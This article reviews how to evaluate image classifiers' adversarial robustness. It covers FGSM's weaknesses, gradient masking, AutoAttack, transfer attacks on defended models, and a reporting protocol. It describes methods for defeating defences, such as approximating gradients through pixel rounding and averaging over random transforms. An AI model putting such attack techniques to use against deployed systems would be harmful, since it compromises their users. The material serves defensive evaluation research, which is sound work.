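A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers can't calculate this exactly for a large network, so they run attacks and count the inputs on which every attack fails. The count gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of the remaining inputs. A model with 40% accuracy under FGSM has a robust accuracy of at most 40%, but if its accuracy under FGSM is 95%, the true figure could be 90% or zero. For example, the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step attacks had almost no accuracy under an iterative attack.

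*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack. The paper, co-written by Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, points out that the method was designed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and that many defences resist it almost perfectly, some only through gradient masking. It also warns against testing a model with the attack used to train it, and against counting near-duplicates such as I-FGSM and PGD as separate tests.

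For max-norm limits, they suggest starting with PGD and doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with a step size of 1, white-box attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 steps, although some cases have required a million.

Iterative attacks can fail too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design.

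Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. PGD also gets a zero gradient, however many steps it takes. An attacker can avoid the problem by rounding in the forward pass but skipping the rounding when calculating the gradient. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.

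Athalye and colleagues used this technique on several defences. For others that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Their attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less on six of the seven defences, excluding any adversarial training those defences included, and to 55% on the seventh.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though each defence's developers had tried to tailor attacks to it. They concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks* that nobody can automate this tailoring.

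AutoAttack has become a standard test for comparing models. It runs several different attacks that require no tuning, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if they all fail. The resulting accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. For example, if one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 60, accuracy is 60% under the first and 70% under the second, but the model resists both on only 40 images.

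RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with ε = 4 for ImageNet. The nine leaderboard models tested in *RobustBlack* had robust accuracies from about 25% to 60%. These accuracies are also upper bounds, because Melamed and her co-authors fooled ImageNet classifiers on images where AutoAttack had failed.

### Warning signs

An attacker allowed many steps could choose to take just one, and an attacker with access to the target could still send it an image made on another model. Extra steps or access should therefore never make an attacker worse off. If a single-step attack beats an iterative one on the same known model, or a transfer attack beats a white-box attack on the same target, either the model's gradient is misleading or the researcher set up the stronger attack badly.

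Athalye and colleagues list both results as signs of masked gradients, along with three others: random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, a larger ε does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on ε fails to reach 100%. Carlini and colleagues include all five in their checklist. They note that when ε is half the pixel range, or about 128, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

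The adversarially trained Inception v3 shows why researchers need more than one of these checks. Attacks computed on other networks fooled it more often than attacks computed from its own gradient, which revealed the gradient masking. Comparing single-step and iterative attacks would not have revealed it, because the iterative attack was far stronger, as it normally is.

Accuracy that rises under attack is also suspicious because it can come from label leaking, but labels can leak even when overall accuracy falls. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Goodfellow's original FGSM paper and found label leaking on 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. The classifier got these digits right only when the attack had used the true label. Nobody had noticed because FGSM still raised the overall error rate. Kurakin and colleagues recommend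 using the model's predicted label rather than the true one in single-step tests.

These rules describe what the best available attack should achieve, but a particular algorithm can break them even on a model with no masking. FGSM, for example, can overshoot and become less successful as ε grows. This drop is a warning sign of masking only for attacks that can stop early.

FGSM beating I-FGSM on a different model is not a warning sign either, because neither attack uses that model's gradient. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradient. This is not a warning sign, because VGG-16 may be easier to fool.

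When a warning sign appears, Carlini and colleagues recommend examining the images on which only the weaker attack worked. Researchers can also plot the loss after each step, try smaller steps, and transfer attacks from a model as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defence. A model that passes every check may still be vulnerable, and Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

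### Transfer risk and the 2016 advice

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for an attacker without access to the target. The table gives the range of results at ε = 16 for their four Inception networks.

| Attack | Error on the surrogate | Transfer rate | Error on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
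| I-FGSM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

FGSM did best by both measures of transfer, but its lead over I-FGSM averaged 15 points in transfer rate and only 5 points in error rate. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on more images, so the images that transferred were a smaller share of that larger total. An attacker who sent every altered image without first checking which ones fooled the surrogate would have gained little by choosing FGSM.

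The advice was reasonable for the attacks available at the time, but MI-FGSM made it out of date a year later.

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues include FGSM for reference but build most other kinds of attack on MI-FGSM. They do not publish a list of required baselines, but among attacks that change how the gradient is calculated, they treat VMI-FGSM (2021) as the baseline that newer attacks should beat. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks they list after it, 10 had a lower average success rate. They blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers test a new attack only against weak or unrelated ones. They recommend comparing attacks of the same kind and testing separately whether different kinds work well together.

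### What makes a comparison unfair

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two common problems. Researchers add a new attack to an old one and compare the combination with the old attack alone, which doesn't show whether the new attack is better. They also give the attacks different amounts of computation.

DI randomly resizes and pads the image before calculating each gradient. Admix, a later method, blends in parts of other images and by default averages the gradient over several altered copies. When Zhao and colleagues gave five such methods the same number of copies, DI, the oldest, always did best, and Admix transferred very poorly. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Admix has a higher average success rate than DI, 56.6% against 49.6%, possibly because it uses more copies.

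Comparing attacks at the same number of steps can be unfair, because one step can require a single gradient or dozens. Suya and colleagues propose comparing attacks by running time, which is closer to what limits a real attacker. They found that some attacks succeed more often when the time they save is used to run more steps.

More steps do not always help. Zhao and colleagues found that the transfer success of momentum attacks levelled off within 10 steps and sometimes fell after that. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, so that the ranking of attacks does not depend on a poorly chosen stopping point.

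Wang and colleagues add that researchers should save altered images in an ordinary format before testing them, because many studies use fractional pixel values that an image file can't store. This matters less for FGSM, because if the original pixels and ε are whole numbers, the altered pixels are too, and saving the image as a PNG doesn't change them. An iterative attack with steps of 1.6 usually leaves fractions, which are rounded when the image is saved.

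### Transfer attacks against strong defences

Most transfer studies use ordinary networks as targets, so their results are weak evidence about defended ones. *RobustBlack* tested black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4. It counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer, so errors on clean images did not count as successes.

LGV, a transfer attack that uses many retrained copies of the surrogate, succeeded 90.1% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 2.9% on an adversarially trained one. MI-FGSM succeeded 1.7% of the time on the adversarially trained network. The study did not test plain FGSM, which would probably have done no better.

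AutoAttack, which had access to the defended ResNet-50, still succeeded 43.8% of the time. A developer who tested the network only with transfer attacks would have missed nearly all of its vulnerability. More computation did little to help. In a test apparently run at ε = 16, taking five times as many steps raised MI-FGSM's success on a defended network from 10.5% to 12.7%.

Part of the weakness came from the choice of surrogate. Against a highly robust transformer, the Ghost Networks attack succeeded 0.5% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.2% with an adversarially trained one. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change of surrogate cut its success from 49.4% to 18.0%. Consistent with this, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the target and surrogate had very different designs.

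Models that did better against AutoAttack generally also resisted transfer attacks better. One exception was a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second of the nine models under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than networks with only basic adversarial training. The study suggests that the ordinary network made it vulnerable to attacks computed on ordinary surrogates. A white-box score therefore can't fully replace transfer tests when the main threat is attackers without access to the model.

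### Cheap training examples

Single-step attacks save the most computation during training, because developers have to generate new attacked images throughout. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch. Making those images with a one-step attack took 16 gradients and updating the network took 32, for a total of 48 per batch. Their iterative attack took 20 steps at ε = 16, which would have raised the total to 352.

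Networks trained on adversarial images became more resistant to every single-step attack tested and lost less than 1 percentage point of clean accuracy. This gain depended on the direction of the perturbations. Under FGSM at ε = 16, accuracy was 72.5% for a network trained on attacks aimed at a random label, 36.7% for one trained only on clean images, and 32.7% for one trained on images perturbed with random signs.

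At the time, they saw no benefit from training on iterative attacks. Later researchers did, and Athalye and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD images kept 47% accuracy at ε = 8. A scheme that needed less computation, which combined stored iterative examples from an earlier model with new single-step ones, kept only 15% at about half that ε.

The best single-step training methods now do as well as PGD training, but catastrophic overfitting remains a danger, and testing with FGSM cannot detect it. Developers who train on single-step attacks should therefore check the network regularly with a multi-step attack during training, and with AutoAttack at the end.

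### What FGSM still adds to an evaluation

FGSM requires one gradient calculation per image. In the 2026 benchmark, untargeted attacks take 10 steps and targeted attacks take 300. Attacking its 1,000 images therefore requires at least 10,000 gradients for an untargeted attack and 300,000 for a targeted one, compared with 1,000 for FGSM. Attacks that average over nearby points need more gradients per step. For example, an attack that uses the current image and 20 neighbours needs 210 gradients per image over ten steps. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report these gradient counts because many recent attacks transfer better partly by calculating more gradients.

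FGSM also has no step count, step size or momentum to tune. Two researchers who use the same model, image, label and ε should get almost the same altered image. The result of I-FGSM depends much more on the number and size of its steps.

This makes FGSM a useful check on a badly tuned iterative baseline. I-FGS²M, an attack that gives larger steps to pixels with larger gradients, beat plain I-FGSM on all seven ordinary targets in the 2026 benchmark. It averaged 25.0% and I-FGSM averaged 19.6%, but both did worse than FGSM, which averaged 28.5% with a tenth of the steps.

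### A reporting protocol

Researchers who want to measure how much strength FGSM loses on transfer should report:

- Results at several values of ε. The gap usually widens and then narrows as ε grows, so a single value can make the same pair of models look very different.
- Success only on images that every tested model classifies correctly without an attack. Otherwise, ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks and usually make the gap look smaller.
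- White-box and transfer results from the same altered images, together with a white-box attack on the target. The extra attack separates the effect of mismatched gradients from any difference in how easy the two models are to fool.
- A control that raises or lowers each pixel by ε at random. Some targets change their answers under any noise of that size, which researchers could mistake for evidence of shared gradients.
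- A comparison at matched perturbation length, for example with FGSM's step shortened to the average length of the iterative perturbations. Longer perturbations tend to transfer better, so at equal ε FGSM may win only because it changes the image more.
- Several surrogates from different families, including at least one adversarially trained model. A low success rate with one surrogate may mean only that its gradient is a poor match for the target's.
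- At least one strong iterative transfer attack, such as VMI-FGSM, with its settings and the number of gradients it uses. Without this result, a target that resists FGSM could seem safe from transfer attacks in general.
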